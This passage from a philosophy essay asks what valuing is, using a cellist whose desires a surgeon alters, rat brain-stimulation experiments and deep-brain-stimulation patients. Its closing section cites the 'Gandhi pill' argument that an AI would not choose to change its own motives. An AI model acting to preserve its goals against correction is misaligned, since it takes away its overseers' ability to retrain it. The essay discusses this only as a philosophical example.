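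Letting Ines choose how to reflect may not settle the matter, because she may be undecided and the surgeon could alter that choice as easily as he altered the rest. Asking which method she would choose under ideal conditions is circular. Her later approval of a method wouldn't help either, because the woman who collects bottle caps will approve of whatever led her to collect them.

Smith hopes for convergence, at least about morality. He analyses right action as what a person would desire to do if she deliberated according to valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable as far as it goes. If principles like this are valid for every rational creature, good reasoning should lead people to the same moral judgements wherever they start. But Smith concedes that there may be no such principles, and says that all judgements that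 actions are right would then be false unless we revised our idea of rightness. He also reports that Lewis refuses to link rationality to genuine values by treating the disposition to value them as part of rationality. And a principle about relieving pain wouldn't settle whether Ines should play the cello or the clarinet.

Partial agreement between methods may be enough for some purposes. Perhaps some reasonable ways of reflecting would lead Ines to music and others to medicine, but none would lead her from what she values today to a life spent on the slot-machine game. We could then say that the game would be a mistake for her without settling which method is ideal.

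Even if an oracle gave Ines a single clear answer, that she would value the clarinet under ideal conditions, she could reasonably ask why that should matter to her now. Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of the dispositional theory should reply by rethinking what the inquiry is for. People who ask whether their commitments have value may want to go through the thinking and feeling for themselves. They would then not welcome the oracle's answer, just as someone starting a thriller does not want to be told who the murderer is.

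### Caring about something

A person can judge something good without caring about it. Ines thinks studying medieval Icelandic is a fine way to spend a life. She would defend it sincerely, and she might sign a petition to save a university department that teaches it. But if the department closed, she would think it a pity and soon forget about it. It would be odd to say that she values medieval Icelandic in the way she values music.

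Scheffler's account explains the difference. Ines believes that medieval Icelandic is worthwhile, but she isn't emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, and it gives her no reasons when she decides what to do. But she would be elated if her quartet won a prize and miserable if it broke up, and she turns down other work to keep time free for its rehearsals.

Emotional vulnerability has to concern the thing itself, because people also get upset when their urges are thwarted. Ines becomes agitated when her phone dies in the middle of the slot-machine game, but if the company withdrew the game and her urge to play disappeared with it, she would feel only relief. By contrast, when she imagines the quartet breaking up, she has something to mourn now, even if she imagines her wish to play in it disappearing too.

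Other versions of the view require less reflection. Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that young children can care about things before they can think critically about their own desires, and that some people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. If so, a person can value things without a worked-out conception of the good life. Svavarsdóttir treats valuing as an attitude toward the thing valued, not toward one's desires. This attitude underlies lasting dispositions to feel, act and deliberate in certain ways, and to pay attention to the thing and whatever seems related to it.

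She also mentions someone who cares about keeping his surroundings spotless but doubts that spotlessness has much value. She uses this example in her case against Lewis, whose theory leaves no room for a gap between what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions and what is valuable. The example also suggests that a person can be attached to something while thinking it less important than his attachment would imply. Scheffler holds that valuing something requires believing it has worth, so on his account this would be a borderline case of valuing at best.

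Attachments to particular things also favour the caring view. In discussing whether morality is a matter of reason, Smith considers the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. They could list what they loved about the city, but they couldn't have rationally justified loving those things rather than the attractions of Berlin. They loved Leningrad because they grew up there. Smith thinks this needn't have troubled them, whereas people who fight for justice believe that justice deserves their devotion. He draws this contrast to show what is special about moral concern, but the citizens surely valued their city. Similarly, if Ines loves the cello because her grandmother happened to own one, she can value it without believing that everyone who prefers the clarinet is mistaken.

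The main difficulty for the caring view is that people's feelings can persist against their better judgement. Watson's woman who shrinks from divorce may feel real dread when her marriage is in danger. Scheffler can deny that she values the marriage, because she no longer believes it worthwhile. On a version of the view that doesn't require this belief, she may still value it, and her dread is evidence that she does. That isn't absurd, since some people find out how much they value a marriage only when they try to leave it, even after convincing themselves that they should.

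### Valuing as a matter of degree

Perhaps no single feature makes an attitude a case of valuing. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, argues that to value something is to have a characteristic pattern of dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences in certain ways. He applies the same approach to desire, using the example of a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. The father provides what she needs and doesn't interrupt her homework. He feels good when he hears of her successes and anxious when she isn't working. He also makes plans that fit the goal and rejects desires that conflict with it. On this view, the pattern doesn't have to come from any further inner state, so even an alien with a very different mind would have the desire if it had the pattern.

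Nobody fits such a pattern perfectly. Each disposition holds only under normal conditions, so the father won't encourage homework if the house is on fire. Schwitzgebel compares valuing with personality traits. A person is an extravert if they match a certain profile closely enough, and a woman who makes friends easily but hates parties may be a borderline case. He thinks the same of a dieter who reaches for a chocolate cake while sincerely telling himself he shouldn't have it. In Schwitzgebel's view, the dieter has a mixture of dispositions, some toward eating the cake and some against it, whereas others would say he has two conflicting desires.

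On this account, desiring something, valuing it and believing it good are not sharply separate. Schwitzgebel describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour, Ethan, who had an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lives as though the truck matters more than the education, we could say that he wants it more, values it more or thinks it more important. These statements describe largely the same pattern, though "valuing" suggests something longer-lasting and closer to intellectual endorsement.

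If Schwitzgebel is right, a change of values is also a matter of degree. The bottle-cap operation alters nearly all of Ines's dispositions towards music, including how she spends her evenings, what she daydreams about and what she would defend in an argument. The clarinet operation changes her dispositions towards the cello but leaves almost all her dispositions towards music intact. Schwitzgebel also denies that desires are things we can count, so he would be wary of saying that the bottle-cap operation removed exactly one ultimate preference and added another.

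The drawback of Schwitzgebel's account is that it gives no fixed point at which an old value ends. He says that the match has to be close enough and that the standard depends on the context. Two of Ines's friends could agree about all her dispositions after an operation and still disagree about whether she values music. Schwitzgebel would probably say they have nothing more to find out, just as there is nothing more to find out about whether the woman who hates parties is really an extravert.

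### Changing judgement without feeling, and feeling without judgement

These views agree that the slot-machine urge isn't one of Ines's values, as long as it stays as isolated as it was at first. She doesn't want to have the urge, sees nothing good in the game and doesn't care what happens to it. On Schwitzgebel's account, she has some of the behaviour that goes with valuing and very little else. The verdict would change if the urge lasted for years and she began to plan her days around it, defend it to her husband and look down on people who didn't play, but by then her endorsement and her feelings would have changed too.

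Two more operations show where the views differ. The sermon operation changes only Ines's judgement of music and, with it, her wishes about her own desires. She wakes up convinced that music is a frivolous way to spend a life, and she wishes she could stop wanting it. But she still longs to play, is still delighted when a pupil does well and is still miserable when the quartet quarrels. The numbing operation changes only her feelings. She is as sure as ever that music is worth spending a life on, she wants to go on wanting it, and she keeps rehearsing because she thinks it worth doing. But even the most beautiful playing doesn't move her, and she wouldn't be sad if the quartet broke up.

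| Operation | If valuing is wanting to want | If valuing is judging good | If valuing is caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine | Values unchanged | Values unchanged | Values unchanged |
| Bottle-cap | Values changed | Values changed | Values changed |
| Sermon | Values changed | Values changed | Unchanged, unless caring requires a belief in the thing's worth |
| Numbing | Values unchanged | Values unchanged | Values changed |

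Scheffler thinks valuing something requires both belief and emotional vulnerability, so either of the last two operations is enough to stop Ines from valuing music. On Schwitzgebel's view, either one would probably leave her somewhere between valuing music and not valuing it.

Depression is a poor guide to the numbing operation. When Barak stops responding to his partner, we can suppose that the illness is interfering with his old dispositions but hasn't removed them. If he would be moved by her good news again once he recovered, he may have cared about her all along. Ines has no such dispositions towards music left to recover, because the surgeon removed them. Her friends might admire her for keeping up the rehearsals, but they would probably also say that music no longer means anything to her, and the judgement view has no good way to explain why they would be right.

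The sermon operation also raises a difficulty for the caring view. Ines may resign from the quartet, sell the cello and tell her pupils to find something better to do. If she still values music because she cries when she hears it, then she is giving up one of her own values on principle, like a man who has come to think his patriotism is a vice. That seems a fair description of the man in the first year. If he still acts on the principle twenty years later, and the anthem still moves him, it is much less clear whether we should call the principle or the feeling his values.

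## What brain stimulation shows about wanting, liking and valuing

After the slot-machine operation, Ines pursues something she neither enjoys nor approves of. Psychologists at the University of Michigan produced a similar condition in rats by stimulating a small part of the brain whenever the rats came near a particular object. Doctors have also seen patients' tastes and urges change during treatment with drugs or implanted electrodes. The rat experiments are much better controlled than the medical cases, but only the patients can say whether they approve of what they want.

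### How wanting and liking differ in the brain

Ines's desire to be on time for rehearsal rests on what she believes and plans, while her urge to pick up the phone when it buzzes is more immediate. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) treats considered desire as a different process from "incentive salience", or "wanting" in quotation marks, which is the pull that a thing or a sign of it exerts when someone meets it. Normally this pull makes a considered desire more urgent, but in addiction it can draw a person toward something they have no considered desire for. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out that the pull can also operate without a conscious goal.

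Researchers measure a rat's liking by watching its mouth. Rats and human infants both lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water and gape when they taste something bitter, according to *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 essay that summarises this research for general readers. The reactions also change as enjoyment does, so a hungry rat licks its lips more for sugar than a full one does. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks too, because he thinks a creature can have such a reaction without feeling any pleasure.

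He cites a study of thirsty volunteers who saw pictures of faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind of face changed how the volunteers rated their own mood. If people's sincere reports can leave out this much of what influences their behavior, we should be careful with patients' descriptions of what an electrode has done to them.

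Dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, seems to matter much more for wanting than for liking. The 2011 essay lists several findings that support this. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, yet chocolate milk tastes as good to them as to anyone else. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but don't lick their lips more when they get it. When a drug raises people's dopamine, the size of the rise correlates with how much more of the drug they say they want, not with how much they say they like it. The two systems overlap, and a single neuron can carry both signals, which may be why people so rarely notice the difference. Still, the brain's structure does not rule out an operation that changes what someone wants without changing what she enjoys.

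### Choosing a rat's favourite for it

The Michigan researchers stimulate neurons with light, a technique called optogenetics. They inject a modified virus that carries the gene for channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein, and the neurons that take up the gene start making the protein. They also implant a thin optical fibre with its tip just above those neurons. When blue laser light comes down the fibre, the protein lets charged particles into the cells and the neurons fire. The extra firing stops when the light goes off. Control rats have the same surgery and light, but their virus lacks the gene, so the light doesn't make their neurons fire. The light affects only the cells that make the protein, whereas an electrode affects any cells near it. The experimenter can also switch the light on at the moment a rat performs a particular action.

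Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used this technique on the central amygdala, a brain region involved in both fear and appetite. Rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for intravenous cocaine. The laser came on with the sugar for some rats and with the cocaine for others. By the fourth day, these rats chose the laser-paired reward 87 per cent of the time, while control rats chose the two rewards about equally. When only one reward was available, the stimulated rats went for the laser-paired one within about 3 seconds but took 97 seconds on average to go for the other.

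The researchers therefore decided which reward each rat preferred. But rats will work for either reward without stimulation, so the experiment shows only that stimulation can determine which of two attractive rewards a rat pursues.

In another experiment, Warlow and colleagues put rats in a chamber with an object they normally avoid, a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. The laser came on whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod, and touching the rod gave the rat a shock. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding towards it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats touched the rod an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They hovered over it and sniffed it, and most chewed it. When a large block stood in the way, they climbed over it.

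The stimulated rats probably didn't enjoy the shocks. They flinched from each one as the control rats did. An earlier study had also found that this kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more but didn't make them lick their lips more when they tasted it. Stimulation made rats more fearful in a different set-up, where a tone warned of a shock through the floor that they could not avoid. When the tone came again on a later day, the stimulated rats froze for longer if the laser was on. If the stimulation simply made whatever came with it pleasant, they should have frozen less.

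The researchers also looked for a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Rats drawn to the rod had high levels of it in many of the areas that were active in rats pursuing sugar or cocaine. Warlow and colleagues interpret this as motivation without pleasure. The flinching and freezing support that interpretation, but the brain activity alone could not have established it, because some of those areas can generate pleasure as well as motivation.

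Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University found limits to how far such stimulation can change which drink a rat chooses. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, they gave rats two bottles and used a laser to stimulate the central amygdala whenever the rats drank from one of them. When both bottles held the same drink, the rats drank more from the one paired with stimulation. Rats normally have a mild preference for sugar over maltodextrin, another sweet drink, but stimulation could reverse it. It did not reliably make them drink more alcohol when the other bottle held sugar, which they strongly preferred.

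Fraser and colleagues are unsure why the Michigan rats were so much easier to steer towards cocaine. They point out that the cocaine went into a vein, so the rats didn't have to drink it, and that the Michigan laser stayed on for a fixed 8 seconds whatever the rat was doing. If people are like the Johns Hopkins rats, a surgeon using this method would find it easier to move Ines from the cello to the viola than to bottle caps.

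The drinking records also support the distinction between wanting and liking. Rats come back to a drink more often when they are more motivated to have it, and they lick longer at each visit when it tastes better. The stimulated rats mostly made more visits, and their visits were rarely longer.

### The rats that went back to the rod

The Michigan laboratory has since repeated the shock-rod experiment to find out which neurons were responsible. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, compared rats in which the light could excite every type of neuron in the central amygdala with rats in which it could excite only one type. To target a single type, they used rats bred to make an enzyme only in those neurons, and a virus whose gene works only in neurons that contain that enzyme. The light excited all types of neuron in 26 rats, only neurons with D1 receptors (one kind of dopamine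 receptor) in 19, only neurons with D2 receptors in 4, and only neurons that release a signalling chemical called CRF in 8.

Each session lasted 20 minutes, or until the rat had received 20 shocks. The rod took up about 2 per cent of the floor, so a rat could easily stay away from it. Over the first three days, the D1 rats took an average of 14.5 shocks a session and the rats with general stimulation took 13.9, compared with 1.75 for control rats. Rats with stimulation of D2 or CRF neurons avoided the rod as the control rats did, though the D2 group had only four rats, too few to show much. Every D1 rat chewed or nibbled the rod at some point.

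On the fourth day, the laser stayed off but the rod still gave shocks. The D1 rats took 2.1 shocks, about as many as control rats. The rats with general stimulation took 3, slightly more than controls, so they may have learned some lasting attraction to the rod. When the laser came back on the fifth day, both groups again took more than 11 shocks. If stimulation had simply trained the rats to seek the rod, the D1 rats should have kept seeking it for at least part of the fourth day.

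Nguyen and Berridge tested how hard the rats would work to reach the rod by putting a shoebox-sized barrier across the chamber, which hid the rod unless a rat stood on its hind legs. Each time a rat climbed over and touched the rod, an experimenter lifted the rat back to the safe side. The D1 rats climbed over and got shocked about 10 times a session, the rats with general stimulation about 12 times, and control rats 1.4 times. Since the rats had to climb over a barrier to reach something they couldn't see, the light can't merely have made them chew or touch whatever was in front of them.

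The rats might still have wanted the rod only as a means of getting the laser, as an addict might put up with a painful injection to get the drug. To test this, the researchers let the rats earn a second of laser by poking into a hole or touching a metal spout, with no rod and no shocks. Nearly 40 per cent of the rats with general stimulation never worked for the laser. Neither did some of the D1 rats, about 40 per cent in one of the paper's figures and 20 per cent in another. Yet the rats that wouldn't work for the laser had taken almost as many shocks as the others, about 14 a session compared with 17.

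Only four D1 rats in this comparison refused to work for the laser, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove much. Those four crossed the barrier to be shocked about 6 times a session, against 12 for the D1 rats that did work for the laser. But 6 crossings are still several times the control figure, and two other findings count against the idea that the rats wanted the rod only for the laser. A rat could have had the laser without any shocks by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but no rat settled for this. The stimulated rats also showed no special interest in a dummy rod that gave them the laser without the shocks. However, Fraser and colleagues found that their rats would reliably lick empty bottles or poke a hole for stimulation alone. The laser may well be part, but not all, of the attraction for many rats.

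This test resembles offering Ines a pill for the discomfort of her slot-machine urge. Some of the rats refused the laser on its own but still went to the rod. If values are ultimate preferences, these rats seem to have acquired a new value. The preference lasted only as long as the laser was in use, but an ultimate preference doesn't have to be permanent.

The object of the new preference is harder to identify. Warlow and colleagues saw that a rat would sometimes hold its paw back from the rod, as if to avoid a shock, before its interest brought the paw too close. They suggest that wanting something that hurts may differ from wanting to be hurt. Nguyen and Berridge agree that the rats may have wanted the rod and not the shocks, which probably stayed unpleasant. But the shocks contributed to the rod's attraction, since the rats weren't especially drawn to a rod without them. Nguyen and Berridge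 suggest that stimulation has to coincide with something that already stirs the animal, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. Warlow's rats weren't attracted to a block of wood either. On this hypothesis, a surgeon couldn't use the method to make someone want just anything, and bottle caps, for example, might be too dull.

The rats also seemed to seek out scents and sounds linked to the rod. D1 rats spent 571 seconds of a 15-minute test in a chamber with a scent they knew from under the rod, and 329 seconds in one with a scent from their home cage. They also poked into holes twice as often on the day when doing so could produce a sound that had accompanied the rod. But they poked into the hole that produced the sound no more often than the one that did nothing, so the sound may only have excited them. By contrast, the rats in the 2020 experiment had learned to tell the two holes apart.

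None of these measures tests valuing in the sense of endorsement. A rat can't say whether it would give up its attraction to the rod if it could, and according to Frankfurt, animals have no second-order volitions, so they can't side with or against a desire. A human in the same state might be horrified by it, as Ines is by her urge, or might come to defend it. Nguyen and Berridge mention volunteers who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock. Left alone with nothing to do for 15 minutes, several gave themselves a shock or two, and one gave himself 190. We can't tell from the number whether he was bored or curious, or had come to think well of being shocked.

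### Wanting a taste that had always been disgusting

A desire can also change suddenly without laser stimulation. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made salt attractive to rats by changing the state of their bodies. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.) The researchers ran water about three times as salty as the sea through a tube into each rat's mouth. Just before the salt water arrived, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

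After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that triggered the signals of severe sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in this state before, because laboratory rats eat plenty of salt. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The rats went to it at once and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They still ignored the lever that signalled nothing and treated the sugar lever as before, so they had not simply become more excitable.

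At that point the rats had only ever found such salty water disgusting, so they couldn't have been seeking a pleasure they remembered, as someone does when she returns to a restaurant where she once ate well. They seem to have combined their knowledge that salt follows the lever with the new state of their bodies. *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which also found that a cue could become attractive when the rat had never liked what it signalled.

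Unlike the shock rod, salt became pleasant as well as attractive. Most of the rats started to lick their lips while the lever was still out. When the researchers gave them the salt water itself, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking as on any earlier day. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* likewise describes a need for salt as strongly raising both wanting and liking. So the experiment shows that rats can begin to want something before they have had a chance to find out that they would now like it, but not that they can want what they don't like.

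Dopamine neurons show the same reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty solution normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, and the rats licked less. When the rats were short of sodium, they licked vigorously, and the neurons responded more strongly to the salty solution than they had to sugar.

Several days after the test, when the rats' sodium levels were back to normal, Robinson and Berridge presented the salt lever again. It had lost most of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the strong salt water in the meantime. The rats probably had a disposition all along to want salt whenever they ran short of it, and the injections only triggered it, so it would be odd to describe this as two changes of values in a week. In Dietrich and List's terms, saltiness began to motivate the rats and then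 stopped, while their way of ranking things stayed the same. The shock rod is different because rats presumably have no standing disposition to seek out electrified metal.

People have many dispositions like the rats' need for salt. Hunger, thirst and illness change what they want and like, sometimes within an hour, and we don't usually find this puzzling. So when a desire suddenly appears and then disappears, we have to ask whether it comes from a lasting disposition triggered by a change in the body. It is not obvious whether this explains a 60-year-old man's sudden passion for country music.

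### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a continuous electric current, usually from a battery in the chest. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a 59-year-old man who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He had obsessive fears of uncertainty, sought constant reassurance and hoarded things. Drugs and therapy had not helped enough. In December 2006, surgeons in Amsterdam placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward.

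Mr. B.'s anxiety and obsessions began to decline within six weeks. After six months, with behavioural therapy as well, his symptom score had fallen from 33, in the extreme range, to 8. He felt calm and confident and began calling himself "Mr. B. II", the new and improved version of himself.

Around this time he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio by chance, and it moved him deeply. Mr. B. had never been a great music lover. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and above all the Rolling Stones. Now he bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years without tiring of it. He liked the deep, raw voice, especially in the recordings from Cash's later years. He would walk up and down the room to the music, feeling like the hero of a film. But when the stimulator's batteries ran down or it cut out, he stopped listening to Cash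 without noticing and went back to his old favourites.

Mr. B.'s case resembles the clarinet operation, with Cash's voice corresponding to the clarinet's tone and the Rolling Stones to the cello. But Ines has always thought music well worth making, whereas music had mattered little to Mr. B., so he acquired a much stronger interest in music as well as a new object of desire. Unlike in the shock rod case, he also clearly liked what he wanted. On the caring view, he probably came to value Cash's music, since he arranged part of his life around it and it moved him whether he was happy or sad.

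Mantione and colleagues consider several explanations. The nucleus accumbens might store musical preferences itself, or the current might have changed how it works with other parts of the brain to process rhythm and tone, which Mr. B. said gripped him. They don't think Cash was simply a new obsession, because Mr. B. enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before he played it and was not distressed when he couldn't listen. The music may also have suited his new confidence. Mr. B. said that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation.

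The timing favours an indirect explanation. Mr. B.'s doctors had fixed the stimulator's settings within about six weeks, but he became a fan only after about six months, when he happened to hear a Johnny Cash song on the radio. The stimulation probably made him receptive to music of that kind, rather than directly giving him a love of Cash, as the surgeon gives Ines a love of bottle caps. If he had heard another singer with a deep voice and a steady beat, he might have collected that singer's records instead.

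Mr. B.'s old taste returned whenever the current stopped. This is the best evidence that the current caused the new one, but it doesn't show how. Losing power would also have interrupted the treatment of his anxiety, and if he liked songs about outlaws because he felt bold, they might have lost their appeal as soon as he felt timid again. The interruptions were accidents, not planned tests in which neither he nor his doctors knew whether the current was on. He was also a single patient, whom his doctors wrote about because he was unusual, so we can't estimate from his case how many people with such electrodes develop a new passion.

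The reversal doesn't show that his love of Cash was false, either. Ines's love of the cello depends on her hearing, and she might lose it if she went deaf, but nobody would say it had never been hers. Deciding whether a taste that depends on a device is authentic takes a separate argument. It would help to know what he thought of Cash while the stimulator was off. On Lewis's account, he still valued the music if the CDs no longer moved him but he wished they did, and he didn't if he wondered why he had wasted his money on them. Mantione and colleagues report which records he played but not what he thought of the others.

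### Urges that come with a prescription

Drugs can redirect desires on a much larger scale. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain. Some who have never gambled begin to gamble compulsively, and others can't stop shopping, eating or pursuing sex. The urges often fade when a doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug.

In a survey of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease that Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, about 17 per cent of those on a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse-control problem, compared with about 7 per cent of those not taking one. A survey taken at one time can't prove that the drugs caused the difference, because doctors don't choose at random who gets them. But many patients' urges began after they started the drug and faded after they stopped, and together with the survey this is strong evidence that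 the drugs were the cause.

In some patients, these urges may be the human version of the slot-machine operation. But a survey of symptoms doesn't show whether a patient enjoys gambling, or whether he is ashamed of it or thinks his family is making a fuss about nothing. On the endorsement views, a man who is ashamed of his gambling has kept his values and acquired an unwelcome desire, while the values of a man who sees nothing wrong with it may have changed. Telling these cases apart requires asking patients how they feel about their gambling, preferably both on and off the drug.

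### Patients' reports and the dispute about personality

Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation. Afterwards, the patients moved much better, but about two-thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Some had lost interest in their work, and some had developed marital problems.

It isn't clear how much of this the current caused. After such an operation, doctors usually reduce the patient's dopamine drugs, which can cause apathy. A sudden recovery is also disruptive. Someone who has organised her life around an illness has to find something else to do, and her husband no longer has to nurse her. A woman may also feel unfamiliar to herself because she can suddenly dance, even if her values haven't changed.

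Gilbert and colleagues have argued more generally that ethicists' claims go beyond the evidence. In a 2018 review, they found that more and more authors were discussing changes to personality, identity and autonomy after deep brain stimulation, but very few studies had gathered first-hand evidence of such changes, and most of those were small. When paper after paper cites the same striking case, it can seem typical of patients in general.

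Their criticism is fair about how often such changes happen. It is weaker against the claim that they are possible, because one well-described patient would establish that, and Mr. B. comes close. The thin evidence also doesn't show that the changes are rare, because standard questionnaires could easily miss them. A man who gives up the Rolling Stones for Johnny Cash, for example, may get the same score for sociability as before. A better study would ask patients and their relatives before surgery what the patients want, enjoy and approve of. It would repeat the questions afterwards with the stimulator on and off, and put them to similar patients still waiting for the operation.

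Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a patient whose doctors had reason to ask him what he wanted both with brain stimulation on and with it off. He was a 62-year-old Dutchman with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease, let him move again but made him manic. He had grandiose ideas, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. His doctors could find no stimulator setting that relieved the disease without causing the mania, and drugs for the mania didn't work. With stimulation off, he was calm and able to make decisions, but he was bedridden and would have to live in a nursing home. With it on, he could get about but would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

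The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because they judged him competent then. He chose to have it switched on and to go into the hospital.

His choice doesn't show that he valued being manic. He may have wanted only to walk, and accepted the mania because it came with walking, as Ines might accept a noisy flat because it had room for a quartet. If his doctors could have offered him movement without mania, they would have learned much more from his answer. A refusal would have been no easier to interpret. Had he chosen the nursing home, he might have been protecting a calm temperament he valued, but he might also have feared the psychiatric ward or preferred to stay as he was just because he was used to it.

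## Does refusing to be changed show that a trait is valued?

Suppose the surgeon offers Ines a pill instead of an operation. If she takes it tonight, she will wake up tomorrow with no love of music. She will remember every concert and play as well as ever, but music will interest her about as much as bottle caps do now. She refuses, even when he offers her a year's income to take it. Her refusal seems to show that she values her love of music.

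Refusing to be changed is some evidence that a trait is valued. People tend to describe their own values flatteringly, and a refusal that costs a year's income is harder to fake than a description. This test also seems to classify Ines's desires correctly, because she would immediately take a pill to remove her slot-machine urge. On Lewis's account, to value music is to want to want it, and someone who turns down money to keep a desire presumably wants to have that desire.

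But the pill would end her love of music, which is a trait, and probably also her playing, which is the object of that love. We can't tell from her refusal alone which of these she is protecting. She may be protecting neither if she just doesn't trust the surgeon.

### Why almost any desire is a reason to keep it

Ines wants coffee tomorrow morning, and tonight the surgeon offers her a pill that would remove this desire. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on whether changes of desire can be rational, uses a coffee example to set out one way of deciding. On this approach, Ines should compare the possible outcomes by her present desires, as she would in any other decision. People tend to bring about what they desire, so without the desire she is less likely to make the coffee she now wants. By her present desires, the pill leads to a worse morning, and she should refuse it.

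This reasoning applies to nearly every desire. The paper points out that, by that logic, we made a huge mistake when we gave up childhood desires, such as wanting to be an astronaut. It therefore rejects the reasoning as a rule for deciding which desires to keep, but the reasoning may still describe how people respond to offers like the surgeon's. If so, Ines could refuse to lose her love of music for the same reason she refuses to lose her taste for coffee, and her refusal would show only that she wants to play.

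Even the slot-machine urge gives her a reason of this kind, since an evening without the game is worse by the urge's standard. She would still take the pill because so many of her other desires favour it. So a refusal reflects the balance of a person's desires, and one strong desire can be enough to produce it if no other desire opposes it.

Refusing to be changed doesn't reliably show that a trait is valued, even if values are ultimate preferences. If Ines drinks coffee only to wake herself up, she may turn down a pill that would stop her wanting it because she doesn't want to be drowsy at rehearsal. In that case she would be protecting her desire for coffee as a means of staying awake, not as an ultimate preference.

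### Desires that can lapse without loss

Coffee is a slightly odd example, because many people who want coffee tomorrow want it only if they will still feel like it then. *The Desire Machine* asks how Ines, who wants coffee now, should rate a morning on which she has it but doesn't want it. Most people would probably say that the coffee would be wasted on her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit described desires like this as conditional on their own persistence. Like Ines's wish for sardines on Friday, such a desire gives its owner no reason to refuse a pill that would remove it.

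A joke about spinach helps show which desires are conditional. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, borrows the joke from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and explains that it is funny because the child's only reason for not eating spinach is that he dislikes it. When he imagines liking it, that reason should disappear, but he applies his present dislike to the imagined case.

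Enoch compares him with a woman who is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, and with a man who is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery. Nobody laughs at either of them. The earth's orbit and the wrongness of slavery don't depend on what these people would have thought, so it makes sense to hold both fixed when imagining a different upbringing.

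Ines might say that she is glad she loves music, because otherwise she would stop playing, and playing is wonderful. Enoch asks readers to try the joke on their own taste in music, but doesn't tell them what to conclude. Ines is making the child's mistake if she means that playing is a pleasure, because it wouldn't be one once the pill had worked, but not if she means that playing is worth doing whether or not she enjoys it.

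Enoch uses the joke to test whether a subject is objective, meaning that its truths hold whatever we think or feel about them. The joke may be a better test of whether a desire is conditional on our still having it. Ines wants her grandmother's cello to stay in the family after she dies. She will have no desires by then, so this desire can't depend on her still having it. But she doesn't think a stranger who doesn't care where the cello goes is missing an objective truth.

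### Gandhi's pill

A well-known refusal of this kind comes from writing about artificial intelligence. Around 2006, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the claim that a powerful enough AI was bound to rewrite its own code and break any constraints on it. He replied that an AI might be able to change its motives but have no motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. Others have since used Gandhi in the example, as in the title of an AI Alignment Forum post, *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*.

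Gandhi has an excellent reason to refuse the pill, since people would die if he took it. But this reason concerns the victims, not his gentleness, which he could regard as only a safeguard. Ines might also refuse her pill for other people's sake, because her pupils would lose their teacher and the quartet would lose its cellist.

To test whether someone values a trait itself, we can ask whether he would still refuse to change it if the object of his desire were safe either way. Suppose Gandhi will spend the rest of his life alone in a cell, where he can't hurt anybody, and a rich man will feed a thousand hungry families if he takes a pill that makes him want to kill. If other people's lives are all that matters to him, he should take it. If he still refuses, he probably cares about what kind of man he is, or thinks it bad for anyone to want to kill, even harmlessly.

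Whether and how we can make the object safe for Ines depends on how we describe it. If she wants her pupils to play well, we can promise them another good teacher. If she wants to play, we can suppose that she has signed a ten-year contract with the quartet and always keeps her word. But if she wants to play with delight, we can't make the object safe, because delight in playing is part of both the object and the trait that the pill removes.

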